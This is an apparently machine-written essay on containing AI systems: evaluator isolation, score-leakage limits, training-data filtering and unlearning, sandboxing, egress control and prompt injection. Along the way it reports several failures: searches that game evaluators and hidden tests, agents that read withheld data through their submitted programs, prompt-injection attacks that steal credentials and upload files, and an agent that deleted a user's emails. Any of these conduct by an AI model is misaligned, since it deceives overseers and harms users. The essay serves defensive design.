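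The tension arises because the designer of an open-ended search influences its results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and any incentives that the resulting agents acquire. In most machine learning, the explicit incentive is a fairly direct translation of the ideal, such as a score for accuracy. In open-ended search, it is a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, which was not part of that incentive, and people who use birth control, which works against it.

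They offer few confident recommendations, and their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which dates from 2025 in its first version, apply the argument to agents built on language models. They list seven risks:

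- unpredictable results
- loss of control in exchange for creativity
- values that drift as the system changes
- results that nobody can trace or reproduce
- wasted computing
- harm to society, including unclear responsibility
- an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety.

The drift and the unpredictability matter most for containment because they limit what inspectors can learn. If later products must differ from earlier ones, someone who approves the search after inspecting the first thousand knows little about the next thousand. Sheth and colleagues therefore want monitoring throughout the run, with lightweight automatic monitors passing doubtful cases to people. They also suggest keeping new candidates close to known safe ones, capping their complexity, updating the system's alignment training as it changes, and repeating safety tests.

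Their case for the three-way trade-off is weaker. They call it structural, but their main evidence is an agent platform that grew quickly and had hundreds of security flaws. Several of their other examples also come from personal assistants, such as an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. Those are real failures, but they come from a different kind of system than a search like AlphaEvolve, which has a fixed evaluator and no access to email.

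Results from program search suggest that withholding information can help or hinder a search, depending on what the designer withholds. Georgiev and colleagues found that showing AlphaEvolve fewer examples, only the solutions to small cases, helped it find programs that worked for all cases. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once they told it that one of a certain size was possible. The designer therefore has to find out whether withholding particular data helps or hinders the search.

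Taking away a search's control over scoring seems to limit it much less. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, which divides a search into deciding which lines to pursue, building candidates, and judging them. A coding agent has complete freedom to build, but other software does the deciding and judging. EvoTrias set new records on benchmarks in mathematics, computer systems and algorithm design, and its model costs were 64% lower than those of a rival that lets four agents direct the search as well. When Ai and colleagues gave the agent access to the evaluator, its scores rose without a matching improvement on new cases. Designers should therefore take judging away from the search, since this apparently doesn't make it less creative.

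### What a confined search needs

A confined search needs a problem statement, an evaluator it cannot alter, a compute budget, and data invented or reduced for the purpose.

The problem statement has to contain everything the search would otherwise need to look up. Setting up a run for the mathematical problems took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent months discovering constraints they had not known to write down. Mathematical problems often come with a natural score, which probably explains much of the difference. A scheduling company should expect an experience closer to that of the subject experts.

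A problem statement can also give the search too much information. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three leading language models wrote programs for graphics processors in a loop that kept whichever version scored better. Three of the task descriptions accidentally included the settings for the final test, which was meant to be hidden, and some winning programs contained a special case for exactly those settings. When Gallego removed the settings from the descriptions and ran the searches again, the special cases disappeared.

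Because the evaluator runs the candidate programs, it must be protected from them as well as from the search program. In one task in *AgentDiscover* (2026), programs had to balance a workload they were not supposed to see in advance. The agent's sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems) blocked access to the workload data, but the programs it submitted ran where they could read it, and their scores rose from 0.25 to 0.44. A list of forbidden words failed to stop this, so the developers moved the scoring into a separate process that candidates could not access.

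Telling an agent to stay away from the evaluator is not enough either. EvoTrias gives this instruction, but also runs the evaluator as a separate service where possible and blocks attempts to read it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends isolating each run "by construction, not instruction", after one agent read another's unfinished solution through shared storage.

An evaluator can be wrong even if the search cannot tamper with it. In some of the mathematical problems, a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve exploited this with solutions that broke the condition between those points. The remedy for this kind of reward hacking is a better evaluator.

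The compute budget should limit the number of evaluations as well as the hours of computing. Where luck affects the score, each extra attempt is another chance at a lucky high score. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that one agent submitted 311 attempts at a computer game; its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Capping evaluations also limits how much hidden data the scores can reveal.

The company could generate artificial logs with realistic arrival times and job sizes but no real customers, and let the search use them freely. These logs will be wrong in places, and a search is likely to find rules that exploit the errors. The company therefore still needs to score some candidates on real logs, which the search can access only through the evaluator.

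### How much a score can leak

Data kept behind an evaluator can still leak, because every score depends on that data. One agent in *EdgeBench* reconstructed hidden answers by making more than 400 submissions and studying the detailed errors returned. The organisers responded by giving less detailed feedback and capping submissions.

A designer can calculate the most that scores could reveal. A score with 1,024 possible values carries at most 10 bits of information. After 100,000 evaluations, the total is at most

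100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 bits,

or 125 kilobytes, which is enough for about 20,000 words of plain text. If the evaluator says only whether a candidate beats the best so far, each answer carries at most one bit, and the limit falls to 12.5 kilobytes. A real search would learn much less than this, because most scores largely repeat what earlier ones revealed.

The same count shows how far anyone can trust the scores. The field of adaptive data analysis studies what happens when people choose each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if all the answers together fit in *k* bits, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible series of answers. If each series, taken alone, has at most a β chance of leading to a misleading result, the overall chance of a misleading result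 is at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> × β.

Suppose the evaluator averages scores between 0 and 1 over *N* independent test cases. For a candidate that someone chose before seeing any scores, the chance that the average is off by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2ε²*N*</sup>. To outweigh the factor of 2<sup>*k*</sup>, the evaluator needs roughly

*N* ≈ 0.69 × *k* / (2ε²)

test cases. With ε = 0.05 and a million bits of answers, that is about 139 million cases. One-bit answers reduce it to 14 million, which is still more than most evaluators have.

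Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found a way to reveal far less. They designed it for prediction contests, where entrants submit many attempts against the same hidden data. The evaluator compares each attempt with the best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set step η, the evaluator publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the published score can improve only about 1/η times, and the full history of *t* attempts fits in

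(1/η + 2) × log<sub>2</sub>(4*t*/η) bits.

For 100,000 attempts and a step of 0.01, this comes to about 2,600 bits, or 325 bytes. The evaluator then needs only about 360,000 test cases for the same accuracy, though the step adds an error of up to 0.01. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a later, randomized version whose worst-case error shrinks faster as the number of test cases grows.

However, a search learns little from an evaluator that mostly repeats its previous score. AlphaEvolve benefits from detailed feedback, and Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results from a smoothly varying score than from a simple count. Dwork and colleagues suggest a way round this, in which analysts can use one set of data freely but can consult a second set only through a mechanism that reveals very little about it. The scheduling company could likewise give the search detailed scores on artificial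 logs and use the Ladder for real ones.

Limiting the number of bits restricts how much information leaks, but not how sensitive it is. A single bit can reveal whether a particular drug company ran jobs last Tuesday. Dwork and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish short answers from differential privacy, which adds enough noise to keep any one person's record from noticeably affecting the output. The company therefore still needs its log-stripping script.

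The calculation also assumes that information about the hidden logs can get out only through the scores. Error messages and running times can carry information too. In *AgentDiscover*, whatever a candidate printed went back to the agent, and later candidates used it to raise the score to 0.201, from an honest best of 0.153. If the scores are the only path, the limit also applies to the winning program. However long that program is, it can contain no more information about the hidden logs than the evaluator released.

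### Accepting a result without trusting the search

People who take a result out of confinement need a reason to accept it that is independent of how the search found it. A formal proof is the strongest such reason. For one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The full process worked only for a fairly simple case. In four dimensions the proof was too hard to translate, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

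A far longer proof has since passed the same kind of check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

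Nobody can read 17 million lines, but the checker can settle whether the final statement follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that produced the proof. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which is manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians have known it for more than a century and a half. A data centre has no short, familiar statement of what its rules should achieve. It is easy to write "no job waits for ever" formally, but not "no customer gets worse service for being patient", and proving that a rule meets a specification doesn't make it the right rule if the specification is wrong.

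The certificate also contains no information about whether the model was confined. Lean would accept the same file from an isolated model and from one that had spent a month with internet access. An inspector would need records of the run to find out.

Most results come without a proof, so they are usually tested on cases that were not used in the search. In Gallego's experiment, 16 of the 53 programs that improved on the measured settings did not improve on new ones. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but only 0.9 times as fast on the new ones. Selecting programs by score was enough to produce these failures, without anyone asking the models to cheat. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem when they rescored programming-contest entries on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Gallego recommends hidden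 tests that vary something that can't be guessed from a short list, since a program can be written to handle every item on such a list. Each result returned to the search also reveals a little about the hidden test.

Reading the code works as a check when the code is short. Google DeepMind lists readability among the advantages of its scheduling rule, because engineers can understand the rule, predict what it will do and fix it. But a reader can miss things even in short programs. One of Gallego's winning programs had a rewritten routine that several parts of the program shared, with no suspicious special case for a reader to notice. The rewrite doubled the program's speed in the measured mode but cut it to a third in another.

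Testing a rule in simulation can catch some of the problems readers miss, provided the search did not use the same simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest searching in a cruder simulator and testing in a more accurate one. In the data centre, a different team could build the second simulator and include the wear on cooling fans that the first one left out. If the rule passes, the company can try it on a few dozen machines before using it on the other twenty thousand.

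### When the search returns a planner

These checks are harder to rely on if the search produces a program that makes its own plans. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a search over possible programs can return one that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for the option that best meets some internal goal. That goal might only have coincided with a high score during the search, and pursuing it might lead to different behaviour afterwards.

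In search mode, AlphaEvolve already routinely returns programs that themselves search, because its users want them. In one set of experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs call language models, which can plan. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, anyone confining such a program would also have to confine the language model. The disagreement is over whether a search would return a program that plans beyond its task.

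One reply is that searching involves much less than planning. An evolved program that spends 100 seconds looking for a better network has no information about the computer it runs on, and it stops when its time is up. Its goal is also known, because the user supplied the score. This reply is convincing for mathematical constructions, but less so when the candidates are neural networks that must handle many different tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expect optimisers to be more likely in that case, because one general method of finding answers can replace many separate ones.

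Another reply, that people can read the result, holds for a page of code but not for a large neural network, and EvoTrias already works on a program of 680,000 lines.

Planning also takes time to run, so an evaluator with a strict time limit should favour programs that act directly. Hubinger and colleagues agree that penalising running time works against optimisers. They also argue that a preference for short programs favours optimisers, because a compact planner can do the work of a long set of rules. A designer who rewards short code to make it easier to read may therefore also be favouring planners. A firm limit on running time seems safer than a preference for short code, with human readers checking the programs that pass.

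Ecoffet and colleagues worry less about goals that differ from the search's objective. They think that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's only incentive. That may be true, but it should not reassure anyone responsible for containment, because it describes a search whose products escaped its control.

The most dependable precaution is to restrict what the search may return. For example, a scheduling rule might read a job's waiting time, memory use and expected length, return a priority, and keep nothing in memory. Such a rule cannot store a plan. When a task needs a more complicated program, whoever installs that program should confine it as tightly as the search that produced it.

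## Limiting what a model learns in training

Even if a designer withholds every file about virology from a search system such as AlphaEvolve, the system's language model will still contain a good deal of knowledge about the subject from its training. To prevent this, developers can filter the training data, steer chosen knowledge into removable parts of the network during training, or try to erase it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

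Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The average prediction error is called the loss. Developers first train the network on a huge general collection of text, and often continue with a smaller, chosen set, which is called fine-tuning.

### Filtering the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the subject. Any document containing at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely the text is to be hazardous. The filter discards documents that score above a threshold. Only about one document in ten reaches the classifier,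 so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

The threshold determines how many hazardous documents the filter misses and how many useful ones it discards. On a test set in which about 36% of documents were hazardous, the word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web, so the word list's flags are wrong more often there.

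Suppose that 5,000 of a million web pages are hazardous. The word list removed 8.4% of O'Brien and colleagues' web text, which would be about 84,000 pages here. If it still catches 98% of the hazardous pages, it misses 100 of them and discards about 79,000 harmless ones. With the classifier added and a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%, or 9,400 pages. If 4,000 of those are hazardous (an invented figure, like the 5,000), the filter misses 1,000 and discards 5,400 harmless pages. The second filter keeps about 74,000 more harmless pages, but also 900 more hazardous ones. For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 where they used the classifier. At that threshold, the filter keeps a flagged document only if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

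O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The unfiltered model answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about the target knowledge correctly, and the model filtered by word list alone answered 35%, where guessing would give 25%. This test left out nearly a third of the original questions because three other models had picked the right answers without seeing the questions. In a harder version of the test, where the model rates each answer separately, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, no better than chance. The average score on general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5%, but rose slightly for every model whose filtering used the classifier. They also tried adding false documents about the subject, but these often raised the filtered model's scores.

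In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier on artificial test documents. A large model with written instructions did best but cost too much to run on all the data, so they used a small fine-tuned one. When they added the large model as a second check, the filtering stopped working, and the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. Developers should therefore judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data.

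With the small classifier alone, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is again 25%, and general ability did not drop significantly. That removes a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and left its resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Both filters discard whole documents, although a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, trying to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Token filtering made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the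 computing. Document filtering made it only as poor as one trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little biology, but no other general knowledge.

The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, probably because unfamiliar words are easy to recognise. So a developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject and still train it to decline questions about that subject.

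### Steering knowledge into removable parts

A model still learns from any hazardous text that a filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to limit this damage. Each training step computes a gradient, the set of parameter changes that would reduce the model's error. Gradient routing cancels some of these changes so that text on a chosen subject alters only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a trial on a model of 0.7 billion parameters, using only 20 words related to virology as labels. Even after deletion and some retraining on virology, the loss was 0.182 higher on the target text but only 0.032 higher on general text.

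Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method at Anthropic. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training treated articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- A sample of articles labelled as other subjects ran with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
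- All remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

After deletion, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

The method works partly because the reserved parameters already handle the subject, so even unlabelled text about it tends to change them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with English and Spanish stories in a 64-million-parameter model. After training on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, the rest of the network had learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest model compared was very small by current standards.

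*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After one training run, a developer can offer the model with any combination of modules, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its data. This is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to a model's knowledge. However, anyone who obtains the complete model can switch a disabled module back on, so only deleting the module makes the model unable to use that knowledge.

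In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the fifth of their data that was most medical and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, changing the parameters to make the model worse at predicting them. This made a model of about a billion parameters much more resistant to fine-tuning than filtering alone did, with almost no effect on its performance on general text. Its performance on biology fell somewhat, as happened in most of these experiments.

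### Unlearning afterwards

Unlearning is the only one of these methods that can be applied to a finished model. A common version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on text about the target subject but stays normal on other text. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects the activity instead. These methods can look better than filtering at first. For example, circuit breaking slightly outperformed it on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

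The knowledge is usually suppressed rather than removed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning can reveal supposedly erased facts. *REDaCT* (2026) points out that unlearning must also keep models that write out their reasoning from reconstructing the information in those steps.

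### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that filtering removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability.

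| Work | Model size (parameters) | Knowledge removed | Fine-tuning needed after filtering | Fine-tuning needed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens | Less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens; 92 million with a deleted reserved part | 13 million tokens |
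| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens; 2.09 million with suppression | 0.15 million tokens (filtering plus unlearning) |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | Not tested |

The token counts differ enormously, partly because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one did, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. Quoting a single figure for how well filtering resists tampering is therefore risky. Even the 2.09 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's best result are only about fifteen books' worth of text.

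None of these attacks needs much computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but think good data would be harder to get, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Proposals for legal controls on hazardous data also rely on such data being hard to get.

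Containment depends partly on who can change the model's parameters. A system running on its operator's computers normally cannot retrain itself, so fine-tuning that restores filtered knowledge is mainly a danger with published or stolen models. But an agent that can copy its own parameters and rent processors could retrain the copy, so its operator cannot assume that filtered knowledge will stay missing.

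### Rebuilding missing knowledge

A model may also recover knowledge without any retraining, by working it out from what remains. The best-known test is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris without writing out any reasoning. Other models used individual tosses to work out whether a coin was biased, or used input-output pairs to describe a mathematical function.

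Deleting every explicit statement of a fact may therefore not be enough. However, the model had already learned where Paris was and only had to match the hints to what it had learned. Reconstructing a subject that is entirely missing from the training data is harder. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a model's related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. This also depends on the model having learned those facts.

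Attempts to reconstruct knowledge left out of training may be easier to notice when they take many steps. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained models to apply if-then rules. Models with enough layers did almost as well without writing out the steps as with them, but they still needed written steps for chains longer than those in training. Rathi and Radford expect advanced models to need a lot of written reasoning to make up for missing knowledge, which would give a monitor more to read.

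Looking up the answer is a much easier way to fill a gap. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models did well on questions about the biology removed from their training data. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it is worth adding to filtering, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Filtering therefore protects an agent with a search tool only if something else restricts what the agent can read.

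This weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can access.

It is less clear whether larger models fill gaps better. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as models grew, mostly because the unfiltered models improved faster. But containment depends on what the filtered model can do, and in Maiwald and colleagues' study that also increased with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation between model predictions and laboratory results for viral mutations rose by 0.071 with filtering and by 0.196 without it.

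Leading models are also far larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few samples a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large, well-trained models extract useful information even from very noisy text, which makes this more plausible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question, and cites a case in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss model.

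### What reasoning can and cannot recover

How well filtering lasts depends heavily on the kind of knowledge removed. Suppose a bank assigns ten-digit account numbers at random. Without hints, any guess at a customer's number has a one in ten billion chance of being right, however intelligent the guesser. If other documents reveal the first four digits, the chance rises to one in a million, but more intelligence still doesn't help. Names, passwords and private records are mostly arbitrary in the same way, as is the vocabulary in Drexler's example. Some developers already remove such data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers scrubbed sensitive personal information from all its pretraining data. They also removed duplicate text, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated.

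Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a theorem left out of the training data still follows from its axioms. Most scientific knowledge lies in between. At the two largest model sizes, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. This may be because much the same physics keeps viral and other proteins stable, so a model can learn it from the other proteins even when the viral examples are filtered out.

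Measurements are hard to derive by reasoning alone, but a system that can run experiments may not need to, as the evolved radio showed. A designer who relies on a system lacking certain measurements should also check what the system's evaluator can observe.

Filtering works least well on broad skills and tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because only a small share of documents teach them. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. Hacking and defending computers require much of the same knowledge, so a filter can hardly remove one and keep the other. Long-range planning is probably harder still to filter out, since people describe plans in novels, histories and recipes as well as in project manuals.

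The data-centre company most needs to protect its customers' names and habits, which its language model cannot derive. If the company rents a model that someone else trained, it cannot control the original training data, but that data is unlikely to include its private logs. It should make sure nobody fine-tunes the model on the raw logs. If someone does, going back to an earlier copy is much safer than trying to remove what the model learned from them.

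## Limiting what a running system can read and send

A model trained on filtered data can still look up information left out of its training if its operators let it. The operators therefore have to decide what the running system may open and what it may send, since most of the damage from a leak begins when the data leaves. The layers of control, from the outside in, cover the machine the system runs on, the files it can open there, the passwords and keys it holds, the places it can send data, and the data itself, which can carry labels.

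Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes two years of building such layers around the company's model, Claude, in three products. The company is describing its own work, but much of the account covers what went wrong.

Anthropic worries about users who ask for something harmful, models that do something nobody asked for, and outside attackers. A barrier works the same way against all three. For example, none of them can take a key out of the sandbox if it was never put there. Training a model to behave well only changes what it tends to do, so Anthropic designs the barriers first.

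### Separate machines

On the chat website claude.ai, the code Claude writes runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of a computer without giving them a computer of their own. This container's files disappear when the session ends. Little can go wrong for the user, but Claude can't open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

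Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own computer because it needs the user's files and tools to be useful. At first it could read freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

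Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, Claude can read files, but it can write only within the project folder and can't use the network unless the user allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox adds little delay, but users must still be able to judge a command when a request appears.

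More recently, Anthropic has let a second model approve the safer commands. This "auto mode" blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. Anthropic describes it as a layer of protection to use inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox. Auto mode has since become the default on several subscription plans, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

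Most people who use Claude Cowork for office work can't read commands, so asking them to approve commands would achieve little. Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, and the user chooses which folder to share with it. The virtual machine takes longer to start than the other sandboxes, and in the first version a failed start made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine but still runs Claude's code inside it. Anthropic judges that this weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to that code.

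The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers, so administrators can fetch logs afterwards but can't watch activity live. A plan for this much isolation should include a way to monitor what happens inside.

Anthropic's experience with isolation software is more encouraging than what Babcock and colleagues reported in 2017. The failures came from code that Anthropic had written around the mature products, not from the products themselves. In three cases, for example, Claude Code ran material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now loads nothing from the folder until the user agrees.

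The data-centre company's search runs unattended for days, so requests for approval would only stall it. It also doesn't need anyone's personal files. A virtual machine on a separate physical computer would suit it well, because the search would then share very little with the machines that hold customer data.

### Files and keys

File permissions can be more specific than "allowed" or "forbidden". Cowork offers read-only access, read-and-write access, and a mode in which Claude can change files but not delete them. Read-only access is enough for a user who wants a summary of some contracts.

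Keys and passwords need stricter treatment, because whoever obtains one can use it from anywhere. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction came from the user, so Claude's training and filters had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the transfer.

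Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. The agent receives a token that works for one session and grants fewer permissions, and Anthropic can cancel it without locking out the user. The scheduling company can go further by giving its search program no key to the log store and having the log-stripping script put the stripped logs in a read-only folder.

### Egress control

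Egress control limits what a sandboxed system may send out and where it may send it. In Claude Code, all network traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system also applies the sandbox's file limits to every program the agent starts, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, and an agent with open file access can probably change enough of the computer to regain network access.

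A list of approved destinations can also permit much more than its author intended. Cowork's list included Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to work. Outside researchers showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any request to its servers without that session's own token. It also draws the general lesson that approving a destination grants access to every function anyone can reach there.

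The scheduling company faces the same problem if its search program uses a provider's language model over the internet. The provider's address may also offer file storage or web search, and the provider receives everything in a prompt. The company could put its own relay between the program and the provider. The relay would accept only one kind of request, add the company's access key so that the program doesn't need it, and keep a copy of what it sent.

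### Prompt injection and forbidden combinations

The hidden instructions in that file are an example of prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Anyone who can get text to the model, in an email or a web page, can therefore include a command, and the model may carry it out with the user's permissions. Developers train models to resist this and sell filters that detect it. But Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a filter that stops 95% of attacks is still a failure, because attackers can keep rewording a command until it works.

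Willison recommends against giving an agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

In the data centre, customers choose the names of their jobs, so a job name is both private data and untrusted content. A customer could name a job "move this account to the front of the queue". A search program that read the raw logs and called a rented model would have the whole trifecta, because the call would also give it a way to send data out. The log-stripping script, which the company wanted for privacy, also removes most of the text in which someone could hide a command.

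Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third item of the trifecta. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. This matters for the scheduler, because a program with no network access that reads job names and installs its own rules avoids the trifecta but breaks the Rule of Two. The stricter rule is right here, because a customer could use the program to jump the queue.

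The company could satisfy the rule in any of these ways:

| What the company withholds | Arrangement | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The program reads only numbers from the logs, and may install its own rules | It can't use job names, which might help to predict how long a job will run |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The program works on artificial logs, with internet access to look up published methods | Rules may fit the artificial logs better than the real ones |
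| Changing things or communicating | The program reads raw logs on a machine with no network, and an engineer installs the rules | The engineer must check every rule, including for customer data hidden in it |

The first arrangement satisfies Meta's rule but leaves out the engineer, and the company still needs the engineer to catch rules that score well for bad reasons. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a request without reading it.

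Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then make a one-way switch to reading internal data with communication turned off. This is safe only while communication stays off, because the agent still has the web pages in its context. Starting a new session clears the context, but Anthropic points out that agents increasingly keep notes and files between sessions, and an injected command saved there comes back each time the agent starts. Lampson's memoryless rule would prevent this.

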